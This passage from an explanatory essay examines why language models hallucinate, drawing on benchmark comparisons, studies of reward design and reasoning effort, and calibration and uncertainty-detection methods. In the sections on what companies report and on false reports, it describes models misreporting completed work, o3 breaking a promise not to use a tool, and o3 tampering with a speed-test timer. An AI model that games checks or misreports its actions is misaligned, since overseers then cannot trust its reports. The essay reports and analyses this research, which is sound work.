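In a post of 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) confirmed the change that came with Astra. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong answer to 92% of the questions it did not get right, while Astra did so for 51%. Accuracy rose by four points. Artificial Analysis described Astra as hallucinating half as much as Sol, which also holds for wrong answers as a share of all questions, whatever Astra's exact accuracy. The gain in accuracy can explain only a small part of the fall in that share. If Sol had gained the four points but still answered 92% of the questions it missed, it would have been wrong on about 35% of all questions. The rest of the fall, to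 about 19%, came from Astra declining to answer more often.

Anthropic's headline rate, by contrast, rose. In November 2025 its models had the three lowest rates, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 26% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 48%. Claude Opus 4.5 was at 58% and Claude Fable 5.1 at about 73%. Errors per question rose slightly with Opus 4.5, from 31% to 33%, then fell to 24% with Fable 5.1, because Fable 5.1 missed about half as many questions as Opus 4.1. Fable 5.1 answered a larger share of the questions it missed instead of abstaining, but many of these may have been questions where it was harder to recognise that it didn't know the answer than it had been for the questions it had since learned to answer.

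With an error penalty of 1, Astra and Fable 5.1 had nearly the same net score in September. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about five more correct answers than Astra and about five more wrong ones. A hospital would presumably prefer Astra, while someone collecting leads to check would prefer Fable 5.1.

A more cautious model can also give fewer correct answers. In April 2026, according to Jackson and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, 17%, down from 64% for Grok 4. It made less than half as many errors as Grok 4, but its accuracy was at most about 32%, compared with 39% for Grok 4. That limit follows from its net score, which was outside the top three and so no higher than the third-place score of 20.

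The leaderboard's own scoring may have contributed to these changes. By April 2026 AA-Omniscience counted towards Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a prominent overall ranking of models, which therefore penalised errors. Artificial Analysis later made the penalty stiffer, and now gives accuracy 10% of the index and the complement of the hallucination rate another 5%. For a model that gets 60% of questions right, answers half of the rest wrongly and declines the others, these weights make a guess worthwhile only if it is more than about 77% likely to be correct, up from 50% under the net score.

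The timing somewhat supports the incentive account, since Astra and Gemini 4 came after the change. But GPT-5.6 Sol also came after it and had a rate of 92%, so a single ranking was evidently not enough to make OpenAI lower the rate. The scores also do not show what the companies changed in training.

### Knowledge grows with size, caution does not

Developers of the leading commercial models rarely disclose how many parameters they have. Jackson and colleagues therefore restricted their comparison by size to open-weight models, which anyone can download. They found that accuracy clearly rose with parameter count, as Kandpal and colleagues had found for earlier models. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 were the most accurate of the open-weight models. Grok 4 may fit the pattern too, since Elon Musk has said it has 3 trillion parameters.

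The share of missed questions that models answered wrongly, rather than declining to answer, did not fall reliably with size. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, had a rate of 51% and beat the larger Kimi K2 models on net score. Two of Nvidia's Nemotron models, with 9 billion and 49 billion parameters, also outscored models of similar or greater size. Among OpenAI's two open-weight models, the rate was 93% for gpt-oss-20B and 90% for gpt-oss-120B, so a sixfold increase in size made little difference.

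General ability did not predict AA-Omniscience results any better. In 2025, MiniMax-M2 and gpt-oss-120B did well on the Intelligence Index but badly on AA-Omniscience. Llama 3.1 405B did better on AA-Omniscience than either of them, although most general rankings placed it below the leading models of the time.

The most extreme case was MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, which had the lowest hallucination rate on the September 2026 leaderboard, at 1%. It was therefore wrong on no more than 1% of the questions, and it almost certainly got very few right, given how closely accuracy follows size. It seems to have refused nearly every question, and a model that refused them all would have a rate of zero. The next lowest rate, 12%, also belonged to a small model, G9v3-3B.

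Jackson and colleagues suggest that a small model with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, may suit systems that have search tools, because it can identify which questions to pass to those tools. Haiku 4.5 got only 16% of the questions right, but it gave wrong answers to 22%, compared with 49% for GPT-5.

These comparisons mix models from different companies, which differ in training as well as size, so they do not isolate the effect of size. They do show that small models can decline questions and that large models have often failed to do so. Greater size is probably not what has made some large models more cautious since then.

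### What the companies report

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company also tests its models on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error, with identifying details removed. OpenAI gives the new model the same conversations and measures how often a response contains any error and how often it repeats the one the user reported.

Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, and the improvement was greatest at the fastest settings, where the model does little reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that Astra's hallucination rate fell from Sol's 12.2% to 4.2%. It does not name the test used, so it is unclear whether those percentages come from the flagged conversations.

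OpenAI warns that the flagged conversations are especially likely to provoke errors, and that the rates should be much higher than in ordinary use. The selection also affects the comparison between models, because each conversation is in the set only because an earlier OpenAI model made a mistake in it. A later model would probably do somewhat better even if it were no more reliable in general, since it would tend to make its mistakes elsewhere. The set also leaves out errors that no user noticed, and people often miss them.

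The Next Web pointed out that, at launch, nobody outside OpenAI had reproduced the company's figures. Artificial Analysis published its results five days later, using different questions and a different measure, and also found a large improvement. This agreement makes it much less likely that Astra's gain came from how OpenAI chose its conversations.

The same system card also measures how often models misdescribe their own work. In one test, OpenAI gave the model a task that would normally need a search, made the search tool unavailable, and checked whether the final message disclosed this. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose it ten times as often as Astra. In a set of coding tasks chosen to elicit false claims of completed work, Sol misrepresented what it had done four times as often as Astra. Knowing more about the world would not help a model disclose that its search tool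 was unavailable, so this improvement must have another cause. OpenAI says that it changed both the composition of Astra's pretraining data and the grading during reinforcement learning, but not how much each change contributed.

Anthropic reports a change in the opposite direction between two of its own models. It says Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Claude Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers, which means hallucination increased when measured by errors per question. Whether users are better off depends on how many correct answers they gain for each extra error, and on how much harm an error does. If Mythos 5.1 gives two extra correct answers for each extra wrong one, it is the better model only where an error does less than twice as much harm as a correct answer does good. Opus 4.5 had changed in the same way relative to Opus 4.1, giving about seven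 more correct answers and two more wrong ones per 100 questions.

### Is it only a threshold for refusing trivia?

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about the use of AI, objects that such tests measure a model's threshold for refusing to answer obscure trivia. On this view, a fall in the "hallucination rate" is weak evidence that the model has become more reliable at the work people give it.

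The questions are obscure. One is which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas case. Another is which version of NumPy, a software library, first let a particular function accept an empty list as one of its inputs. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, but many experts would look these up, and the models could not look anything up.

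Mollick is also right about the headline rate taken by itself. A model can get a low rate by answering almost nothing, as MiniCPM5-1B does with its 1%. From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy stayed flat while errors nearly halved, which looks very much like a change in the threshold for answering.

But a higher threshold for answering can't explain all of the results. Raising the threshold only replaces some answers with abstentions, so it can't increase accuracy. Astra's accuracy was four points higher than Sol's even though Astra abstained far more often, so Astra must have had more knowledge or guessed better when it did answer.

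Comparing Claude Opus 4.1 with Gemini 4 Carbon shows this more clearly because each gave a definite right or wrong answer to roughly two-thirds of the questions. Opus 4.1 answered 36% of the questions correctly and 31% incorrectly. Carbon answered 59% correctly and 5% incorrectly, on a version of the test that is harder for most models. The share of attempted answers that were wrong fell from about 46% to 7%. The later model was much better at choosing which questions to answer, could answer many more of them correctly, or both.

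The threshold itself also matters. Google's model went from 40 wrong answers per 100 questions to 22 while giving about one fewer correct answer, and this helped its users even if its knowledge had not changed. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar court case can't tell an invented county from the real one, so they are better off with a response of "I don't know".

The complaint about trivia is the stronger part of the objection, because search would remove many of these errors in practice. But a model would still need some knowledge of its own. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a user who asks about "MCP", meaning the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that doesn't recognise the abbreviation may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and retrieve the wrong material. When a search finds nothing, the model must still either guess or abstain,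 as it does on the test.

OpenAI's flagged conversations are a partial answer, since they came from people using ChatGPT for their own purposes, and errors there fell too. However, neither those conversations nor AA-Omniscience measures how often a model is wrong on ordinary questions, because OpenAI collected cases in which its models had failed, and Jackson and colleagues filtered for difficulty. A model that is wrong on 24% of AA-Omniscience is probably wrong far less often about the things most people ask, but we can't work out how much less from the test.

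Models also rank differently from field to field, so one overall score doesn't fit every kind of work. When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.1 led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. A lawyer choosing between models would learn more from the law results than from the overall score, and still more from testing the models on questions from her own practice.

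## Why some reasoning models hallucinate more than the models before them

OpenAI's own tests showed that its o3 and o4-mini models, released in April 2025, invented facts about people more often than the older reasoning model o1. On PersonQA, o1 gave wrong answers to 16% of the questions, o3 to 33% and o4-mini to 48%. This is difficult to explain on the capability view, because o3 was a stronger model than o1. The evaluation group METR found that o3 could complete longer tasks on its own than any other public model.

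The table gives OpenAI's figures. The last two columns can be calculated from the others if both published rates are shares of all questions, as they appear to be.

| Test and model | Accuracy | Errors per question | Abstentions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 31 |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 26 |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | −12 |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 3 |
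| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | −2 |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | −59 |

On PersonQA, o3 gave 12 more right answers per 100 questions than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, was therefore lower, at 26 against o1's 31. o3 would come out ahead if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about 0.7 points (12 divided by 17). Of the answers o3 gave, 36% were wrong, compared with 25% of o1's. On SimpleQA the change was smaller, with 2 more right answers and 7 more wrong ones per 100 questions. o1 had rarely abstained on that test, so o3 had few extra questions to attempt.

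OpenAI said it had expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. It observed that o3 makes more claims overall, which leads to more accurate claims and also more inaccurate ones, and said more research was needed to find the cause. The observation about o3 fits its PersonQA result, but it doesn't explain why o3 attempted so many more questions than o1.

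The comparison also can't show that reasoning makes models hallucinate, because o1 was already a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. Something changed between the two models, but OpenAI's description of the training doesn't include how either model's reward treated abstentions.

Error rates on SimpleQA fell in the next generation. The model that Kalai and colleagues tested as GPT-5 matched o3's 49% accuracy with 7 fewer errors per 100 questions. GPT-5-mini reduced errors by far more relative to o4-mini. It is also a reasoning model, so reasoning models need not make errors as often as o4-mini did.

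### Knowledge, long chains of thought and rewards

A lack of knowledge can't explain o3's errors, since o3 answered more questions correctly than o1 on both tests. It explains only part of o4-mini's errors. A model that knows less should decline more questions, but o4-mini declined only 16% of PersonQA questions, while o1 declined 37%.

Models also hallucinate about things they know. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, added a fact that ruled one out, and asked models which scientist matched. When models had only the two names to choose between, their error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. Models made many of these errors even when they could answer questions about the relevant facts separately. Reasoning should help here, because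 the model only needs to compare facts it already knows.

A longer chain of thought contains more statements, any of which may be false. If a model took 20 independent steps and got each one right 98% of the time, it would complete the chain without a mistake only 67% of the time. But SimpleQA's grader marks only the answer, so a false step counts only if it leads to a wrong answer. A long chain also gives the model a chance to correct a mistake.

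The reward used in training is another possible cause. Developers usually train reasoning models on math and coding problems whose answers a program can check, and they reward only a correct final answer. As with binary grading, a guess then never earns less than an abstention. If every practice problem has a solution, the model is also never trained on one where "I don't know" would be the right response.

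*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) gives three theoretical reasons why rewarding a model only for a correct final answer might increase hallucination. The training signal is very noisy. The model has to keep its output somewhat random to find correct answers. It can also get stuck on a confident wrong answer, because training has nothing better to reinforce if every attempt earns zero. The paper reports that models fabricated more after this kind of training, but this finding concerns false statements made during the reasoning, some of which would never reach the final answer.

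A reward that never favours abstention would lead a model to attempt more questions, which is consistent with OpenAI's remark about o3. To tell whether the reward or the reasoning is responsible, researchers need to change one and keep the other fixed.

### Training on problems that always have an answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, came closest to doing this. They used reinforcement learning to train four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions. A correct answer earned 1 point and anything else earned 0. Every question ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

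They then tested the models on questions that have no answer, including 600 mathematical word problems and 1,032 factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. All four models abstained much less after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of the word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three declined 1% or fewer after training.

In one math problem, someone writes consecutive positive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting at 1, and erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, so the erased number must be 7. Shi and colleagues removed the starting point for their test, which makes 7, 21 and 37 all possible. The trained model assumed there had been 18 numbers and answered 37.

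Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which "I don't know" earned the point.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems declined, standard training | Declined, with 10% unanswerable problems | Accuracy on solvable school problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 83% → 79% |
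| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 80% → 80% |

Both kinds of training used the same algorithm and had the models reason before answering, but only one included unanswerable problems and rewarded the models for declining them. This change raised abstention by more than 75 percentage points in three of the models. The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems. It declined about 90% of unanswerable questions when such problems made up 30% of its training.

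The experiment probably exaggerates how much caution the models lost and regained. Shi and colleagues counted a refusal only if the model gave the exact phrase "I don't know" as its final answer. Pointing out the missing information in other words counted as a failure. Standard training could therefore have taught a model to stop using the phrase, and the modified training certainly taught it to use the phrase again.

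The solvable questions in the tests were all mathematical, which also weakens the results on factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of the unanswerable factual questions after the modified training, compared with 9% after the standard training, but a model that had learned to decline every factual question would have done just as well. The study gives good evidence that the reward controls whether a model declines impossible mathematics problems, but only weak evidence about how it affects questions like those on PersonQA.

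### Larger models and missing information

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer, along with others that had one. The questions without a definite answer ask about things nobody knows, rest on false premises, or leave out essential information. In one example, a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give the dog but doesn't mention its weight.

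A comparison of two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from helps isolate the effect of reasoning training. The reasoning models were DeepSeek's R1 Distill, based on Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1, based on Qwen 2.5 32B. They abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even on mathematics and science, the focus of reasoning training, and often made up the missing information.

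Greater size did not help either. Among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, the largest abstained about as well as the smallest.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward is the cause, but these two reasoning models are only indirect evidence for that. Developers made both by distillation, which means fine-tuning a model on chains of thought written by a stronger reasoning model. Neither model itself went through reinforcement learning for reasoning. Models that did could have passed on a habit of always giving an answer, but the comparison can't establish this.

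A second experiment gives more direct evidence about the reward. It used Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. The first stage used example responses, the second used preferences between pairs of responses, and the third used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Abstention mostly improved during the first two stages and then declined during reinforcement learning. The reward explanation predicts this pattern, and the comparison is between successive versions of the same model.

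The exception was questions with missing context, like the one about the dog. On these, abstention fell sharply in the first stage, before any reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues think the example responses may have included too few questions of this kind. Post-training can therefore discourage abstention even without rewards for correct answers.

The small model that classified each response as an abstention or not matched human labels on 88% of a sample. This is accurate enough to detect large differences, but measurements of small changes between two stages of training are less reliable.

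### Reasoning models with better accuracy

DeepSeek reported that its reasoning model R1 did better on SimpleQA than its earlier model V3, while OpenAI reported more hallucination from o3. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the difference by the models' training. They grouped reasoning models by whether they had been trained with worked examples alone, reinforcement learning alone, or worked examples followed by reinforcement learning. They then compared each model with a non-reasoning version on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier set of trivia questions.

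| Reasoning training | Models compared | SimpleQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base and RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
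| Examples only | Llama 3.1 8B and R1 Distill | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Examples only | Llama 3.3 70B and R1 Distill | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four models with both kinds of training became more accurate on both tests, while most of the others became less accurate. Yao and colleagues conclude that using both kinds of training reduces hallucination and using only one increases it.

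However, they measured accuracy, which does not distinguish a wrong answer from an abstention. By that measure, o3 would hallucinate less than o1, because its accuracy was higher on both of OpenAI's tests. R1 could also have given both more right answers and more wrong answers than V3. Their results therefore don't contradict those of Kirichenko and colleagues, who measured abstention.

Some of the drops in accuracy may not involve false answers. Yao and colleagues found that reasoning models sometimes repeat the same faulty line of thought until they reach their length limit, without ever answering. They saw such repetition in 17.8% of the SimpleQA failures by DeepMath-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning alone, but in only 5.6% of those by GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both kinds of training. Less often, a model's answer contradicted its reasoning. In its reasoning, one model tentatively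 settled on Freddie Keppard as the founder of a jazz group called the Red Hot Peppers, but it then named Fred Hager in its answer.

Yao and colleagues also claim that partial training destroys a model's internal record of its own uncertainty. They trained a classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be right, and reported that the classifier did much worse on the partially trained models. But nine of the ten classifier scores they report are identical to the models' own TriviaQA scores. The lowest is 15.5%, and because the predictions are yes-or-no, reversing them all would raise it to 84.5%. This part of the study probably contains an error, so it is weak evidence for the claim.

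The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but notes that researchers still disagree about models with complete post-training. Part of the disagreement may come from treating accuracy as if it were the opposite of hallucination.

### Thinking for longer

Many reasoning models have a setting for how long they reason before answering. If reasoning itself causes hallucination, the same model should hallucinate more at a higher setting. Because the model's training stays fixed, comparing settings separates the effect of the amount of reasoning from that of the training reward better than comparing two models does.

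*HalluWorld* (2026) checks answers against an artificial world whose facts the researchers control. GPT-5.5 hallucinated 4.8% of the time both with reasoning off and at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose slightly, from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at maximum effort. Most of that increase came from questions about cause and effect, where its rate rose from 20% to 27%.

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini by asking it to fix software bugs that did not exist, so the right response was to leave the code alone. The model did this 61.5% of the time at low reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest setting, a difference within the margin of error of about 7 points. Rewording the prompt helped more. The paper concludes that models need to be told that doing nothing is acceptable, and that telling them to think harder is not enough.

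More thinking appeared to help considerably in one case. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 60,000 names for things that don't exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and asked models about them. Asked what these terms meant, or when and where they originated, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B answered as if they were real 61% of the time at low reasoning effort and 38% at medium. But at medium effort the model often ran out of space before it finished, and Jung and Gonen counted only finished answers. If the unfinished attempts were on the questions most likely to mislead it, the real improvement is smaller than these figures suggest.

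Jung and Gonen also say that reasoning models hallucinated more than other models. That comparison is weak because the models came from different families. Gemma 3 12B, which they did not class as a reasoning model, did worst on most questions in their main comparison. It gave meanings for 87% of the invented terms.

The best evidence that reasoning itself contributes to hallucination comes from questions about real facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that longer thinking did not consistently improve accuracy or reduce hallucination in most of the 14 reasoning models it tested. GPT-5 mini hallucinated more when it thought for longer, largely because it attempted more questions. Some models also invented details that supported their existing beliefs, which made them overconfident.

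GPT-5 mini therefore changed much as OpenAI's models had between o1 and o3, but without any new training. Kirichenko and colleagues saw a similar pattern in s1.1. When they let it reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy rose, while its abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Their results for o1 were mixed.

These findings don't rule out the reward explanation. A model rewarded only for correct answers may have learned to use extra time to find something to say, while a model trained differently might use it to check whether it knows the answer. But the effort tests do show that more reasoning does not always mean more hallucination.

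### Images, tools and false reports

Reasoning models can also be less faithful to the material they are given. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) tested eight reasoning models that accept images against the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. The reasoning models hallucinated more on five tests of visual perception, at both 3 and 7 billion parameters. The paper attributes this to reasoning rather than size, which does seem an unlikely cause. But the reasoning models had also had extra training, so the comparison doesn't show whether the reasoning or the training was responsible.

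Agents can hallucinate tools as well as facts. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which models received requests with no tool available, or with only an irrelevant one. A reliable model would have answered that it couldn't complete the task. Reinforcement learning for reasoning made models more likely to hallucinate a tool, and this tendency grew as their reward increased, even when the training consisted entirely of school mathematics problems that involved no tools.

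This suggests that a habit learned from mathematics can spread to very different tasks. The reward explanation can account for o3's answers about people only if such spread occurs. But Yin and colleagues also saw more tool hallucination when they used a prompt to switch reasoning on. Training rewards can't fully explain a difference that appears when only the prompt changes, so reasoning itself seems to add to tool hallucination.

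False reports about completed actions are harder to connect to the rise in factual errors, because the two problems can evidently move in opposite directions. Besides the agent that lied about its computing quota, Apollo Research described a test in which o3 could get administrator rights only by promising not to use a certain tool. The model made the promise and later used the tool. Yet o3 and o4-mini scored lower than o1 on Apollo's tests of scheming, even though both made far more errors on PersonQA.

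METR's results for o3 point more clearly towards training that rewards passing a check. In a task that involved making code run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by altering the timer so that the code appeared to run implausibly fast. Across all of METR's tasks, about 1% of o3's attempts involved similar tricks. Training that rewarded measured speed would also have rewarded this tampering, but METR studied o3's behaviour, not how o3 learned it.

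At least one later model, GPT-6 Astra, misreports its own work less often than its predecessor did.

### Reasoning or its reward

The evidence supports reward more strongly than reasoning as the cause. When Shi and colleagues changed what their models were rewarded for, three of the four went from almost never declining impossible problems to declining most of them, even though they still reasoned before every answer. Changing how much a trained model reasons has usually had a small effect, and not always in the same direction. Reasoning itself probably does some harm in certain models, as the results for GPT-5 mini and for invented tools suggest.

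The evidence that o3's reward made it hallucinate more is circumstantial. Shi and colleagues studied much smaller models, mostly on mathematics, and OpenAI has not said how o3's training scored abstentions. OpenAI could test the explanation by repeating the final stage of training with a reward for appropriate abstention and running PersonQA again.

Many of these models also seem to detect the problem before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that chains of thought often expressed doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally detect whether a problem can be solved, even when they fail to abstain. Such models don't need to reason less, but they do need an incentive to act on their doubts.

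## Whether models can tell when they do not know

An uncertainty signal helps a model abstain only if it accompanies wrong answers more often than right ones. If a model has a usable signal that its answer is wrong but gives the answer anyway, the fault lies in what its developers trained it to do. Without such a signal, the model lacks competence, and penalties for errors can only make it say less.

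Suppose a model would get 50 of 100 questions right and 50 wrong, but can't tell which are which. A penalty that makes it decline half the questions will leave about 25 right answers and 25 wrong ones, so its remaining answers will be no more reliable than before. With an error penalty of 3, it would score best by declining everything. A model that could tell perfectly would decline only the 50 questions it would get wrong. Actual models fall between these two cases.

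### Early tests of self-knowledge

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They first used multiple-choice questions with lettered options, comparing the probability a model assigned to each letter with how often that letter was right. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size in almost all cases.

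The researchers then had models label their own answers true or false. Without worked examples, the probability a model gave to "true" was usually close to 50%, which is not useful. It became much more informative when the prompt included examples from the same test, or several other answers the model had given to the same question. Answers the largest model rated as probably true were then far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. This advantage grew with model size, which is good evidence for the capability view.

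When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above", even the largest model chose it too rarely, and 20 worked examples did not help. Post-training did not cause this, because the models had only been pretrained.

Finally, the researchers trained models to predict whether they could answer a question before they tried. They had the model answer each trivia question 30 times and used the share of correct answers as the target. The table shows how well the largest model's predictions separated questions it usually got right from those it usually got wrong. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen question from the first group gets a higher score than one from the second. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

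| Test | After training on trivia only | After training on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

A model that had learned to predict its own success on trivia questions was only slightly better than chance at predicting its success on story completion, where it gave nearly every question a low score. Training on a broader set of tasks improved its predictions, even on word problems, which neither version had trained on.

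A model could also do well on this test by learning which questions are hard in general. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had different pretraining data. Each predicted its own successes only somewhat better than the other's, so much of the score probably reflects general difficulty. General difficulty is still a useful guide to when to abstain, but it would not help much with a question that most models can answer and the model being tested can't.

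### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the pretrained GPT-4 was highly calibrated on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, but that post-training made its calibration significantly worse. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions in a set of professional and academic exams, so post-training had distorted the model's confidence without noticeably changing how much it knew.

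Kadavath and colleagues had already found that this kind of damage can be superficial. Their model trained with human feedback looked badly calibrated until they raised its temperature, a setting that spreads probability more evenly across the options. A temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. With two options, that temperature lowers a confidence of 99% to 86%. Raising the temperature never changes which option the model ranks first, so the model must have kept most of its information about which answers were doubtful, and training had exaggerated its confidence in all of them. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a simple adjustment could not repair.

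GPT-4 was nonetheless much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on medical licensing questions. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

More recent work helps identify which part of post-training harms calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied open-ended answers, grouping those with the same meaning. They compared three versions of Mistral 7B, an open model. The first had only been pretrained, the second had also learned from example responses, and the third had then gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the preferred response in each pair. The third version was significantly miscalibrated, and the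 other two were better calibrated.

Their explanation is that pretraining and learning from examples both penalise a model for assigning the wrong probabilities, while preference training does not. In this case, the damage came from training on preferences between responses, not from binary grading. However, rewarding only correct answers also fails to penalise misplaced confidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues also found that pretrained models with a billion parameters or fewer were remarkably well calibrated, and that size made little difference. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that calibration improves with size, but the formats differed, and small models may have done badly on lettered options because they had trouble with that format.

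### Comparing repeated answers

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues turned this kind of disagreement into a general test meant to detect what they call confabulations. These are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, in that the model might easily have given a different one.

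The method has three steps. The researchers first have the model answer the same question several times, usually ten. They then group answers that mean the same thing, using a second language model to judge whether each answer implies the other in the context of the question. Finally, they calculate how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of meaning *c*, which in the simplest version is the share of answers with that meaning. The following table uses invented answers to show the calculation.

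| Question | Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | "Paris" (4), "It's Paris" (3), "France's capital is Paris" (3) | 0 |
| What does the drug sotorasib target? | "KRAS G12C" (7), "KRAS G12D" (3) | 0.61 |
| When is Adam Kalai's birthday? | Ten different dates | 2.30 |

The second value is −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3). All ten answers about France have the same meaning, so their entropy is zero. If we counted each wording separately, the entropy for France would be 1.09, which would wrongly suggest that the model is less certain about France than about sotorasib. A system can abstain whenever the semantic entropy exceeds a threshold.

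Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using five sets of questions on trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70, while entropy based on exact wording and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity each scored 0.69. The classifier did worse when the questions came from a different set than its training data.

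Semantic entropy worked about as well for the small models as for the large ones, with scores between 0.78 and 0.81. But self-judgement seemed to improve with size, as in Anthropic's models. The smaller models' answers therefore contained a usable signal of uncertainty, but these models were worse at using it when asked directly.

The researchers conclude that models are better at knowing what they don't know than earlier work suggested, but "they just don't know they know what they don't know." A model's uncertainty shows in how much its answers to the same question vary, which a user can't see from a single reply. To convey that uncertainty, developers would have to generate extra answers for every question or train the model to express it in one.

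The method both raises false alarms and misses errors. In one example, a model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in some answers and to 1 October 1998 in others. The grouping step treated these as different meanings, so the method wrongly flagged a confabulation. More importantly, a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it every time, giving an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method cannot detect such errors, but did not measure how common these were.

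### Features for known and unknown names

Researchers can also look inside a model, before it answers, for signs that it does not know. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many features, each usually active for a recognisable kind of input. They found some features that were active when the model could recall facts about a name and others that were active when it could not. These features worked across athletes, films, songs and cities.

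To test whether the features affected behaviour, the researchers strengthened them in a chat model. Strengthening the "known" features made the model invent facts about unknown names when it would normally have refused to answer. Strengthening the "unknown" features made it refuse questions about known names, and also weakened the parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about a name.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the pretrained version of the model, which suggests that the model learned to recognise unfamiliar names in pretraining and that only post-training linked this recognition to refusal. This is important evidence for the incentive view.

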